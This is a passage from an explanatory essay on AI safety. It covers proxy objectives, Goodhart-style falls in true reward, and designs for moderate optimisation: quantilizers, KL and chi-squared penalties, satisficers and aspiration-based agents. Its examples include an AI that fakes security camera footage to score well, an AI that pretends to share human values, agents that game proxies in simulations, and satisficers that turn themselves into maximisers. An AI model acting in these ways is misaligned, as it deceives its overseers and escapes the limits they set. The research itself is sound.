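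But the rule is pessimistic, because it has to allow for the true objective lying on either side of the proxy. If the wall ran 60 degrees *east* of north, following it would take the walker 0.97 metres north-east for every metre walked, yet the rule would still require the walker to stop.

The researchers ran simulations in small worlds to find out how often a fall occurs and what is lost by following the rule. Some worlds were grids in which the agent walks towards a corner, including one with a cliff along its bottom edge. Others were branching trees, or worlds of up to 512 randomly connected states. In each world, the researchers drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true objective, and mixed in increasing amounts of the other to create ten proxies. They then optimised each proxy at many strengths.

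True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 cases, and large falls were much rarer than small ones. More distant proxies led to larger falls and earlier peaks. Falls were also larger for agents that gave more weight to the distant future, while the number of states made no clear difference. The 19.3 per cent figure applies to random mixtures of random rewards, so we can't infer from it how often a proxy that people have designed or learned would fail.

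The stopping rule prevented every fall, but it gave up a considerable amount of the true reward. The table shows how much it gave up under one of the two optimisation methods. The results for the other were very similar.

| World | Average loss | Median loss | A quarter of runs lost at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 72% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36% | 70% |
| Plain grid | 29% | 21% | 46% |
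| Tree | 20% | 10% | 36% |
| Random connections | 10% | 0.1% | 15% |

Some runs gained from stopping, because continuing would have reduced the true reward further. Among runs where the true reward would have fallen, the researchers' fitted line implies that stopping broke even when the fall was about a fifth of the range between the worst and best behaviour, though individual results were widely scattered around the line. Guaranteed moderation can therefore give up a lot of value, which makes sense if a fall would be a catastrophe rather than just a disappointment.

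The guarantee also depends on a correct estimate of the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that designers could estimate it from expert judgements of the true reward, if they can get such judgements. If designers underestimate the angle, the agent may do as badly as one that never stops optimising.

Even a correctly measured small angle doesn't make a proxy safe to maximise, because the angle works like an average over states and actions. Suppose a world has a million state-action pairs, each with a true reward of 1 or −1, and a proxy matches the true reward except on one bad pair, which it scores as 99 instead of −1. If we don't remove the parts of the reward that behaviour can't affect, the angle is only about 6 degrees. But a maximiser that could repeat the overrated action for ever would do so and earn the worst possible true reward at every step.

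An agent could also ask for help when it reaches the stopping point. The researchers describe, but didn't test, a scheme in which the agent pauses there, obtains a more accurate proxy with a smaller angle, and continues. They prove that this process ends with the best possible behaviour if the angle keeps shrinking towards zero. The first proxy then only has to be close enough for the first stretch of optimisation.

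### Is value fragile?

These results show how much error an agent can tolerate, but not what kind of error training leaves in a proxy for human values. Much of the long dispute over whether value is "fragile" is about the second question.

Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value has several components, and that losing just one could leave the future almost worthless. Grace (2022) discusses Yudkowsky's example of boredom in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the usual argument for catastrophe. An AI that shares all our values except our dislike of repetition might find the best possible moment and repeat it for ever. Each repetition would contain happiness, beauty and friendship, but most people would consider the result a terrible waste of the universe.

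Grace objects that this example sets a whole component of value to zero, so it reveals little about small errors. Someone who writes down human values from memory might well forget boredom. A system that learns from a huge number of human examples is more likely to include it and get it slightly wrong. She compares this with drawing a face. A child may leave out the nose, but face-generating programs almost never do, although a face without a nose looks just as wrong as a future without variety. (She admits to having once seen a generated face made of neon green goo.)

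She adds that human values already cover a range, because people differ from one another. A future run by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. If such a future would be a disaster by your standards, small differences in values are dangerous whoever holds power, and the problem isn't specific to AI. If it would be acceptable, an AI's values can differ from yours by some amount without causing a disaster. She concludes that anyone predicting catastrophe has to show that alignment won't be close enough to prevent it, not only that it will be imperfect, and nobody knows how close it needs to be.

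Finally, she says she can't describe values that are close enough to human ones for an AI to learn them from plentiful training, but that would be disastrous in practice. An AI might value satisfaction slightly more than joy, or have a slightly different concept of justice, but she doesn't see why either would ruin the future. The one exception she accepts is that training might produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to share people's values. Its real values could then be almost anything.

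One answer to her challenge doesn't involve pretence. Suppose an AI guards a building, and people score its work by watching the security cameras. On ordinary nights, "the building looks safe" and "the building is safe" agree almost perfectly. But an AI that replaces the camera feed with an old recording gets full marks while thieves empty the building. More training data wouldn't correct this proxy if people kept judging by the cameras. The gap is also unlike the differences between people's values, since practically everyone would object to the recording if they knew about it.

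This AI's values are very close to human ones on average over ordinary nights, but its largest error is enormous. Grace's examples of satisfaction and justice involve a different kind of error, which may be small everywhere. Both kinds are possible, so asking whether an AI's values will be roughly right can't settle the dispute.

A moderate optimiser falls in between, and its safety depends on its base distribution. If that distribution is the ordinary conduct of security guards, very few of whom fake the recordings, mild selection will rarely lead to a fake. The optimiser is less safe if the distribution is made up of plans from a system with extensive knowledge of cameras, because faking may be among the first plans the system generates.

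### Typical faces and perfect faces

One weakness of the comparison with faces is that a face generator produces *typical* faces, whereas a maximiser would look for the image with the highest possible face score. When researchers search for the image that a classifier scores highest, they tend to get noise and strange patterns that no person would recognise. Kwa and colleagues likewise searched for strings with high reward scores and found one that a chatbot would practically never write.

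The highest-scoring option can be untypical even when the score has no error. For example, if a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the single most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads. In practice nobody would ever see that sequence, since a typical one contains about 600 heads. Similarly, the single most probable essay according to a language model may be one word repeated, although the essays it normally writes are sensible.

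Grace's defenders can reply that modern image generators learn to produce samples rather than search for the most face-like image, and that more computing power gives them better samples of ordinary faces. If future AI similarly does what a person with good values might typically do, the strange image with the highest face score is irrelevant.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much optimisation future AI will apply. The comparison with faces is strongest for sampling from human behaviour, which applies none, and it fails for a maximiser. A moderate optimiser that generates several faces and keeps the highest scorer is still choosing among faces. As with the rare exploits in the earlier examples, it would be likely to pick a rare monstrous image only if it compared a great many. But an agent that adjusted the pixels directly to raise the score could leave the range of ordinary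 faces after a few steps.

But an agent that stays near human behaviour also stays near human performance. The best of 100 ordinary plans is, on average, at about the 99th percentile. That is excellent for drafting a contract but may achieve nothing against a disease that nobody has been able to cure. Developers have no examples of success to sample from for such tasks, so they have to reward results and let training find ways to achieve them. The case for the safety of moderate optimisation is therefore weakest for the tasks that people would most like AI to solve. Developers already reward language models for results that can be checked automatically, so current models are no longer purely samplers of human text.

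### What "fragile" leaves unspecified

To call value fragile is to claim that a slight change in something else changes the outcome a great deal. The claim is incomplete until we specify what changes and how the rest of the world responds. A slight change in training data may have quite different effects from a slight change in the finished objective. A maximiser and a moderate optimiser may get very different results from the same flawed proxy. A recommender system with a bad proxy would do less damage in a society that monitored its effects and limited its use.

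Two people can therefore agree about human values and the proxy's errors but disagree about whether value is fragile, if one imagines a single maximiser that quickly takes control of the world and the other imagines many weaker systems that people can still correct. The argument about boredom can seem decisive to the first person and irrelevant to the second.

Asking how close a proxy is to human values is more useful than discussing only particular scenarios, because it lets people study one part of the problem separately. They can ask which errors in an objective leave its best outcomes nearly the best by human standards, given limits on which outcomes are possible. The answer applies to any scenario with the same errors and limits. A fast takeover and a slow, competitive economy would differ in which errors were likely and which outcomes were possible.

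A simple model shows how such an answer might look. Suppose a and b measure how far a world departs from the best one in two respects, and

true value = 100 − 100a² − b²

People lose 1 point if the proxy's best world has a = 0.1 and b = 0, but only 0.01 if it has a = 0 and b = 0.1. If the law or the available technology kept a at zero, the AI could make mistakes only in b, where an error of the same size causes a hundredth of the loss.

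Moderation can also do worse than full optimisation in this model. Suppose the world starts at a = 1 with b = 0, where it is worth nothing, and the proxy's best world is at a = 0.1. A maximiser reaches that world and loses 1 point out of 100. An agent that goes only 80 per cent of the way stops at a = 0.28 and loses 7.8 points. When the proxy's optimum is close to the true one, and value changes smoothly between them, stopping early can lose more value than the error in the proxy does. Moderation is worthwhile if the proxy's optimum may be far from the true one and much worse, as in the example with the cameras.

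### How much would a near miss lose?

People who accept that some errors are tolerable still disagree about whether to compare the resulting world with the best attainable one or with today's. A world can be much worse than the best attainable one and still be better than today's.

Suppose an AI gives 99 per cent of the weight to a project people don't value and 1 per cent to people's interests, and it has a million times today's resources to divide. If value is proportional to resources for both, the AI spends everything on the project and people get nothing. If value for both grows with the square root of resources, it gives people about 0.01 per cent of the total, which is about a hundred times today's resources. By that measure, people would be about ten times as well off as they are now, but would have only about 1 per cent of the value they would get from all the resources.

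Such an AI might be safe to live with even though its ideal universe would be almost worthless to people. Whether it would be content with its share or try to seize power is a separate question from whether its values are fragile. The standard is even lower for an AI with a limited job, which only has to choose well among the options that come up in its work, even if people would disapprove of the universe it would build if it could build any.

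The proxy must be much closer to human values if people want nearly the best possible future and value depends on many things together. Suppose the value of a future is the product of ten aspects, each on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. If every aspect reaches 95 per cent, the future has 60 per cent of the best attainable value. If every aspect reaches 80 per cent, it has only 11 per cent. If value were instead the average of the ten aspects, the second future would have 80 per cent. Whether a proxy that leads to 80 per cent on every aspect is a good approximation therefore depends on how the aspects combine.

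The proxy can be less accurate if the outcome only has to be no worse than the present. Today's score of 100 out of 10,000 corresponds to about 63 per cent on each of the ten aspects. If an AI raised nine of them to 100 per cent, the world would be worse than today's only if the tenth fell below 1 per cent. By this standard, only the near-total loss of an aspect, as in Yudkowsky's example of boredom, would cause a catastrophe.

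A moderate optimiser has less room for error because its gains are smaller. If it raised nine aspects from 63 to 70 per cent, the world would become worse than today's once the tenth fell below about 25 per cent. It would probably take longer to reduce the tenth aspect that far, since it gives up less for each gain on the proxy. But it could still cause a net loss by neglecting an aspect in a case where a far more powerful system's larger gains would have outweighed the harm.

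## Which designs limit optimisation, and what do they guarantee?

Stopping early keeps an optimiser moderate only if designers can estimate how far the proxy is from the true objective. Other designs build a limit into how the agent chooses. They limit different things, and some of the limits are much weaker than they look.

### The quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's announcement of her paper gives the example of an AI trying to make money on the stock market. A maximiser would choose the most profitable trades even if they caused a crash. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the trades that human traders might make, weighted by how likely each one is. It ranks these trades by expected proxy score, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to those weights.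 At q = 1 it behaves like the human traders, and as q shrinks towards zero it behaves more like a maximiser.

The guarantee takes two steps to derive. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total probability of q, so it divides each one's probability by q to make them sum to 1. It never picks the others. For every action, then,

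quantilizer's probability of a ≤ p(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, measured in any way that never goes below zero. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

With q = 0.1, the agent does on average at most ten times as much harm as it would by drawing actions from the base distribution. Designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, or even what the harm would consist of, because the proof holds for every harm function c.

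In the earlier example, one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit with a proxy score of 100 and a true value of −10. Every exploit is in the quantilizer's top fraction, so we can calculate the results.

| q | Chance of picking an exploit | Average harm from exploits | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.03 | 3.3% | 0.33 | 1.9 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −10 |

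Exploits cause an average harm of 0.01 under the base distribution. In each row, the quantilizer causes exactly 1/q times that much, so the bound cannot be tightened.

MIRI adds in its announcement that quantilizing is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. For example, best-of-35 selection and a quantilizer with q = 1/35 both make an action at most 35 times as likely as before. But the quantilizer always picks from the top 3 per cent, while best-of-35 sometimes picks a mediocre candidate. The average true value is about 1.9 for the quantilizer, compared with 1.7 for best-of-35.

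### What the bound leaves out

The bound multiplies the harm of the base distribution, so it is useful only if that harm is small. MIRI's announcement says that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results. Suppose half of all ordinary actions gain 1,000 points and the other half lose 1,000. People might accept this because the average is zero. But the losses alone average 500 points across all actions, so at q = 0.5 the bound allows an average harm of 1,000. Within that bound, the agent could choose a harmful action every time if the proxy favoured the bad half.

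Like any agent that stays near human behaviour, a quantilizer is unlikely to achieve things that people almost never achieve. If one in a billion of human researchers' plans would find a cure for a disease, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would find it at most once in a million attempts. For the quantilizer to find the cure half the time, q could be at most two in a billion, and the bound would then allow 500 million times the harm of ordinary plans. An agent that sampled plans would also need to generate about 500 million of them to find one in the top fraction q.

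*Quantilizers and Generative Models* applies this argument to language models. A natural way to get a base distribution is to ask a model to describe how a good person would carry out the task. A single sample gives roughly what a random good person would do, but if the system samples many times and keeps the best plan, that plan may come from a simulated character more capable than anyone alive, perhaps even a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. The post concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

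A commenter on the post replies that the fair comparison is with systems that don't sample from a model of human behaviour, and that an unsafe base distribution is the larger worry. Both points seem right. Another commenter suggests training the model repeatedly on its own outputs, so that its standard for good research gradually improves. But the effects of the rounds multiply, so if each round kept the best tenth of the plans, five rounds could make a harmful plan 100,000 times as likely as at the start.

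Risk also accumulates over many decisions. At q = 0.1, the agent in our example picks an exploit in 1 per cent of its decisions. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one exploit is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent when sampling from the base distribution.

The guarantee is weaker for harm that comes from a combination of actions, because the limits on each decision multiply. If two actions are harmless separately but disastrous together, an agent that quantilizes each decision at q = 0.1 can make the pair 100 times as likely. A harmful sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times as likely. Ranking whole plans and picking from the top tenth makes no sequence more than ten times as likely, but it gives up most of the benefit. With 100 decisions and no exploits, choosing from the top tenth each time gains about 175 points in total, while choosing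 from the top tenth of whole plans gains 17.5, because good and bad choices mostly average out over 100 random decisions.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* develops an intermediate approach for agents that act over many steps. It treats the unknown harm as a penalty incurred at each step and gives an efficient way to calculate what the agent should do. Treating harm this way excludes disastrous combinations of actions, so the method suits tasks where designers have good reason to believe that none exist.

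### Human demonstrations

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, asked when a quantilizer has a better guarantee than either copying people or maximising the proxy. His base distribution is a set of human demonstrations. Let k be the most by which the proxy overrates these demonstrations on average. If the proxy sometimes overrates an action but never underrates one, then

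true value of the quantilizer ≥ its average proxy score − k/q

and no other strategy has a better worst case, provided that q is chosen well. In our example, the proxy overrates each exploit by 110 points, so k is 0.11. At q = 0.1 the average proxy score is 2.7, and subtracting 1.1 gives the true value of 1.6.

The answer changes if the proxy can also underrate actions. If it can underrate them by any amount but overrate them only by up to a fixed amount, the best guarantee comes from either maximising the proxy or imitating the demonstrations, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between. This agrees with the earlier result that a proxy with only small errors is safe to maximise. If the proxy can be wrong by any amount in both directions, only exact imitation has a guarantee. The demonstrations might be acceptable on average only because a few excellent actions make up for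 some terrible ones, and any departure from them could keep the terrible actions and drop the excellent ones.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple tasks. Agents that maximised the proxy gamed it in all three. In the first task, the true objective was to drive a car out of a valley and reach the finish quickly, but the proxy was how far right the car was, so the car stayed on the right-hand hill. In the second, a one-legged robot had to hop forwards, but the proxy was how far it leaned forwards, so it leaned and fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the proxy was the score, and the agent trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points, which the designer didn't want.

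The quantilizers always did better than the maximisers. Their results against plain imitation were much less impressive, although the paper's abstract says that quantilizing outperformed the baselines. The hopping robot did substantially better than an imitator with q = 0.01, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball.

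Part of the reason may be a shortage of data. Carey had 3,835 demonstrations of hopping and 380 of pinball, so an agent that learns from the top 1 per cent has about 38 examples of hopping and 4 of pinball. Another possible reason is that the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, while his agents were neural networks that learned to approximate one.

### Penalties on KL divergence

Developers of chatbots usually limit optimisation with a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model scores the outputs and training adjusts the language model to raise

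average proxy score − β × (KL divergence from the original model)

This is the same trade-off as in Goldilocks' Law, except that a larger β means weaker optimisation. Some developers instead adjust β during training to hold the KL divergence near a chosen value.

The penalty limits the average logarithm of how much more likely outputs have become, which is a much looser limit than the quantilizer's. Suppose one output in a million is an exploit. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a KL divergence of at most log 10, or 2.3 nats, and picks an exploit at most once in 100,000 times. An agent limited only by the same KL divergence could pick an exploit about 20 per cent of the time and otherwise behave normally, and it would do so if exploits scored high enough.

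The limit can fail completely if the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose an ordinary output has a 1/t³ chance of scoring above t. An agent could raise this chance to 1/√t and change nothing else. The table shows what happens as t grows.

| Score t | Ordinary chance of exceeding t | Agent's chance | Average proxy score is at least | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.22 |
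| 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10²⁴ | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0045 |

The average score grows without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. Kwa and colleagues prove that such agents exist for every heavy-tailed distribution of scores, and that the result also holds for language models. If the true value is light-tailed, a tiny KL divergence can hardly change its average. The agent in the last row does what the original model would do 9,999 times out of 10,000, so it is no more useful, however high its score. The proof does not require the error to be independent of the true value.

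Training would not necessarily find these agents. They are one family of high scorers among many, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep rising, in which case the true value could rise too. They prove that if the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no maximum, weakening the penalty raises the true value without limit.

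A search for high-scoring strings suggests that the reward models tested were in no danger of the heavy-tailed failure. Using the best string 1 per cent of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence from the original model and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Designers could remove the danger by capping the score of every output. Capping the *average* score doesn't work, because once the average is close to its cap, the agent gains more by reducing its KL divergence. It can best do that by producing a few outputs with enormous scores and otherwise acting like the original model.

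### When the base distribution is an imitation

A KL penalty keeps an agent close to a base distribution, which is often only a model of people the designers trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an agent can be close to the model but very far from the people. Suppose the people would never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. An agent that matches the model will sometimes take that action, so it has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people.

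This matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives simpler hypotheses more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data so far, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, such as the first email to a certain address, and then predicts that people will start maximising the proxy. Past data cannot distinguish the two. The second needs a slightly longer program, and if it is longer by D bits, it gets at least 2^−D times the weight of the first.

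The imitator therefore always assigns some probability to the switch to maximising. An agent can wait for the event and then maximise the proxy, which adds about D bits of KL divergence once and almost none after that. D is small if the proxy and the event are both simple to describe.

More training data barely helps. As data accumulates, fewer simple events remain that have never happened, so D grows, but Cohen and colleagues prove that D grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting road conditions that are absent from enormous data sets.

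The ideal imitator can't exist in practice, so the experiment tested for the same effect in Mixtral, an open language model then close to the state of the art. One copy of the model played a student, and the agent played the teacher. The agent earned a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the student's replies sounded. A strict budget limited the agent's KL divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

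With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring system rated an empty reply as neutral, at 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. With 10 nats, the agent still used almost all its budget on moving towards silence, but it succeeded only some of the time. The language model GPT-3.5 compared conversations and preferred the original model to the 10-nat agent 85 per cent of the time, and to the 20-nat agent 89 per cent.

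A budget of 10 nats allows, roughly, behaviour that the original model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would repeatedly say nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" in even one conversation in 22,000. If they are right, the agent moved further from human behaviour than the budget indicates. With 10 nats, the agent was silent about as often in longer conversations as in shorter ones, and with 20 nats it was silent more often in the longer ones. Developers should therefore limit the total KL divergence, not the amount per word.

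The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that an agent can easily steer a language model into a simple pattern that people would rarely follow, although the pattern here, a silent teacher, is not a catastrophe. No model waited for a new event and then maximised, and Cohen and colleagues say that both the model and its training were too weak for that.

### An imitator that asks for help

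Cohen and colleagues propose a different base distribution, built on a *pessimistic* imitator, which assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any hypothesis that is still plausible. Suppose there are two possible actions, and three plausible hypotheses give the first a probability of 30, 20 and 0 per cent, and the second 70, 80 and 100 per cent. The imitator takes the first action with probability 0 and the second with probability 70 per cent. In the remaining 30 per cent of cases, a person chooses the action.

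If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the imitator never gives an action more probability than people would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then within 10 nats of the people too, and it cannot do anything that they would never do. Designers can make the correct hypothesis as likely to be included as they want by counting more hypotheses as plausible, but the agent will then ask for help more often. In theory, these requests become rarer as the imitator learns.

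Nobody yet knows a practical way to build such an imitator. An ensemble of models could stand in for the set of hypotheses, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss the hypothesis that matters. They also accept that an agent tied to human behaviour may never perform as well as a superhuman system could.

### Penalising the ratio itself

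Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep an ordinary base distribution but replace KL divergence with *chi-squared divergence*:

χ² = average over the agent's outputs of (agent's probability / base probability) − 1

Chi-squared divergence uses the ratio of the two probabilities where KL divergence uses its logarithm, so it penalises a large increase in the probability of a rare output far more heavily. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a chi-squared divergence of 9. The agent above that picked a one-in-a-million exploit 20 per cent of the time has the same KL divergence as this quantilizer, 2.3 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about 40,000.

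The penalty comes with a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base distribution, which must be above zero. If we measure gains over the base distribution in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

An agent whose gain on the proxy exceeds the square-root term has certainly improved on the base distribution. A stronger correlation makes that term smaller, so the agent can safely optimise more.

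We can apply this to the exploit example if we lower the exploits' proxy score from 100 to 5, which makes r about 0.89. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, the formula guarantees a gain of 0.5 points, and the actual gain is about 1.6. At q = 0.01 it doesn't guarantee any gain, though the actual gain is still about 1.4. If exploits score 100, as in the original example, those few huge scores reduce the correlation to exactly zero, and the theorem doesn't apply. The quantilizers still do just as well, because their results depend only on the proxy's ranking.

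Laidlaw and colleagues also use a penalty that compares how often the agent ends up in each situation with how often the base distribution does. The usual penalty for an agent that acts over time compares their choices of action in each situation. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at every step stayed close to the base distribution's actions, but the patient's blood sugar ended up far outside the healthy range. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that writes a single answer, but they differ once a model holds long conversations or uses tools.

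They tested the penalties in Pan and colleagues' traffic, COVID and insulin simulations, on a chatbot, and in a small world where a robot waters tomatoes. In the insulin simulation, the true objective was the patient's health, and the proxy favoured cheaper treatment. The chatbot's true reward came from a larger reward model. The robot's proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appeared watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better. Traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

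| Setting | No penalty | Base distribution | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −29.6 | −12.3 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Insulin | −599 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.8 | 16.9 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 2.4 | 5.9 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

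Every agent trained with the chi-squared penalty did better than the base distribution, while every agent trained without a penalty did far worse. By our calculation, the penalised agents achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic and insulin simulations, but only 11 per cent in the COVID simulation, presumably because good policies there were too different from the base distribution.

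The advantage for chatbots is small, at 0.13. This is less than the variation between runs with the KL penalty, although the chi-squared results were more consistent. The researchers report each penalty at its best strength, which they found by measuring the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward would have to estimate r and might choose a worse strength.

### Satisficers and aspirations

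A satisficer accepts any option whose proxy score reaches a threshold, so it may still choose the highest-scoring one. Kwa and colleagues model a satisficer that picks at random among the acceptable options. It behaves like a quantilizer whose q is the share of the base distribution that reaches the threshold, so its safety depends on how hard the threshold is to reach.

In the exploit example with the original score of 100, a satisficer of this kind with a threshold of 2 picks an exploit 4 per cent of the time and has an average true value of about 1.9. With a threshold of 3, it picks an exploit 43 per cent of the time and its average falls to −2.4. With a threshold of 4, it almost always picks an exploit. This is because few ordinary candidates reach 3 and almost none reach 4, even though all three thresholds are far below the top score of 100. A designer who sets a threshold without knowing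 what ordinary actions can achieve therefore doesn't know what value of q they are choosing.

In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues describe an agent that has to make the *expected* total of some quantity equal to a set value, called its aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, which only has to reach a minimum, this agent fails if the expected total exceeds that value.

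The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could reach from its current situation. If the aspiration lies between them, the agent chooses at random between two actions, one that would fall short on average and one that would overshoot, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the aspiration. After seeing the result, it sets a new aspiration for the rest of the task and repeats the process.

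Suppose the agent should bring home 2.5 apples on average, and the market sells them in packs of three. It could walk to the market and buy one pack with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home. It could also take a bus that arrives in time with probability 2/3. If the bus arrives in time, the agent aims for an average of 3.75 apples, so it buys one pack with probability 3/4 and two packs otherwise. Both plans average 2.5 apples. The post proves that the method always meets the aspiration exactly if the agent correctly predicts the effects of its actions and the aspiration is achievable.

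But the guarantee covers the average of the proxy, not the true value. The post imagines an agent that has to restore the Earth's pre-industrial temperature and does so only on average, by choosing at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. In the exploit example, an agent can reach an average proxy score of 1.6 by picking honest candidates that score about 1.6, or by picking exploits 1.6 per cent of the time and ordinary candidates otherwise. Both methods satisfy the aspiration, but the second gives an average true value of about −0.2.

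Aiming at a target removes the incentive to keep pushing the score higher and leaves the agent free to choose among many ways of meeting the target. Heitzig and his colleagues want the agent to use that freedom for safety, for example by choosing actions at random or preferring those with less impact. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to goals with several criteria, so designers could set separate targets for features that a single score would trade against each other. Features without a target remain unprotected, as beauty is in Neth's world when an agent aims only for a set level of happiness.

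The experimental evidence is limited. *Aspiration based Q-learning*, a report on a two-month internship under Heitzig, adapted standard learning methods so that agents aim for a target. The agents showed promise in simple problems where they chose repeatedly between a few options, but fell short in more complex environments.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it limits | What designers must know beforehand | What performance it gives up |
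|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer | How much likelier any action becomes | A base distribution with little average harm, and roughly how much | Anything the base distribution almost never does |
| KL penalty | The average logarithm of that increase | A trusted base distribution, and that the proxy's errors are light-tailed | Little if the penalty is weak, but then it also protects little |
| Chi-squared penalty | The average size of that increase | A trusted base distribution, and its correlation between proxy and true reward | From about 15 to 89 per cent of the possible gain in three simulations |
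| KL limit with a pessimistic imitator | Distance from the people it imitates | People who never do the harmful thing, and a set of hypotheses that includes the right one | Human time for answering requests, and most superhuman plans |
| Satisficer | Only the lowest acceptable score | How many harmless actions reach the threshold | Scores above the threshold, if it doesn't seek them |
| Aspiration-based agent | The average proxy score | An accurate model of the world, a reachable target and a safe way to choose actions | Scores above the target |

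The first four designs limit how far behaviour departs from a base distribution, so they can protect features that nobody thought to mention. The last two limit the proxy score that the agent seeks, so they don't protect those features unless something else restricts the agent's actions.

Designers could therefore combine the two kinds of limit. An aspiration-based agent could draw two candidate actions from a trusted base distribution and choose between them in whatever way meets its target. No action would be more than twice as likely as under the base distribution, because the agent can only pick an action it has drawn. If ordinary actions can easily meet the target, two or three draws will usually be enough. If the target is very ambitious, the agent would have to keep drawing until an action scored high enough, and a larger share of the actions it found would be exploits, as with a satisficer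 that has a high threshold.

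## Would a moderate optimiser stay moderate?

These designs limit the agent that developers build, but a capable agent may be able to get around the limit by writing software, starting other agents or changing its own code. A moderate agent might do this even if it has no larger goal, because extreme and moderate ways of reaching a modest goal are equally acceptable to it.

### Why a satisficer might build a maximiser

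Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, considered a satisficer that can modify itself. Its goal is met once the expected number of paperclips reaches nine, for instance when it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. If its plan for getting there is long and complicated, it could turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser carry out the plan. On average the maximiser would do at least as well, because it never passes up a better option. Armstrong's exception is a world where others punish agents for being maximisers. If the plan is hard and the change is easy, changing is the simpler way to reach nine. He concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers write extremely good rules against such a change.

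The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one in its title. Becoming a maximiser is acceptable to the satisficer, but if its original plan also reaches nine, it has no reason to prefer the change. Its choice then depends on how it picks among acceptable plans, which the threshold doesn't determine. For example, an agent that needs ten paperclips could order a box of them or build a factory that never stops, because both plans meet its threshold.

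A commenter on Armstrong's post gave a case where the satisficer does have a reason to change. Sally is a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. On a game show, she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, the host offers her nine, but she gets ten if she refuses. She knows she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expects nine. Sally can therefore reach her threshold only by becoming a maximiser.

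Sally has this trouble because she judges one move at a time. If she could choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it, she would plan to refuse the nine and wouldn't have to rewrite herself. She would still act like a maximiser in this game, because only the best plan is good enough. In a game with several good enough plans, she could pick a modest one.

A threshold on the average also permits absurd gambles. A 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips averages ten paperclips, so Armstrong's satisficer would accept it. Another commenter suggested capping the count at nine before taking the average, which makes the gamble almost worthless. But an agent that maximises a capped count is a maximiser with a limited goal, and such agents have a different problem, discussed below.

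Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, make a similar argument about laziness in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they imagine a very lazy person who gets the chance to create a servant to do all their work for ever. An AI that merely stops when the job is done might likewise find building a harder-working AI just as easy as doing the job itself. They conclude in *Can we just make it lazy?* that satisficing AIs "aren't a stable equilibrium".

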